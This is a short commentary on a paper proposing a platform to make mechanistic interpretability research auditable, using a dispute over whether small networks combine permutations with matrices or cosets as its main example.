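*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a platform to collect criticisms, failed replications and small extensions, which are now scattered over forums, chat servers and private messages. Researchers could attach such results to a paper at any time, turn the lessons into shared guidelines, and record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If one result failed, an auditor could then see which other claims were affected. The paper compares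 the guidelines to established standards in other fields, such as the rules on what biologists must report about experiments that measure gene activity.

Lan and colleagues' main example is the dispute between two papers over whether small networks use matrices or cosets to combine permutations. Both papers had passed peer review and looked credible, but Wu and colleagues later showed that each was only partly right. Lan and colleagues argue that a hospital or a regulator can't rely on findings while such conflicts are possible, and that agreed standards would make the conflicts easier to settle.

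Lan and colleagues' guidelines probably would not have settled this disagreement. They advise researchers to test causal claims with interventions, which both papers had done. A new explanation that accounted for the observations in both papers helped, as did compact proofs to test it. Lan and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is right. Their record of what each claim depends on might have been more useful, because it would have shown that the evidence for the matrices came mostly from patterns that cosets would also produce.
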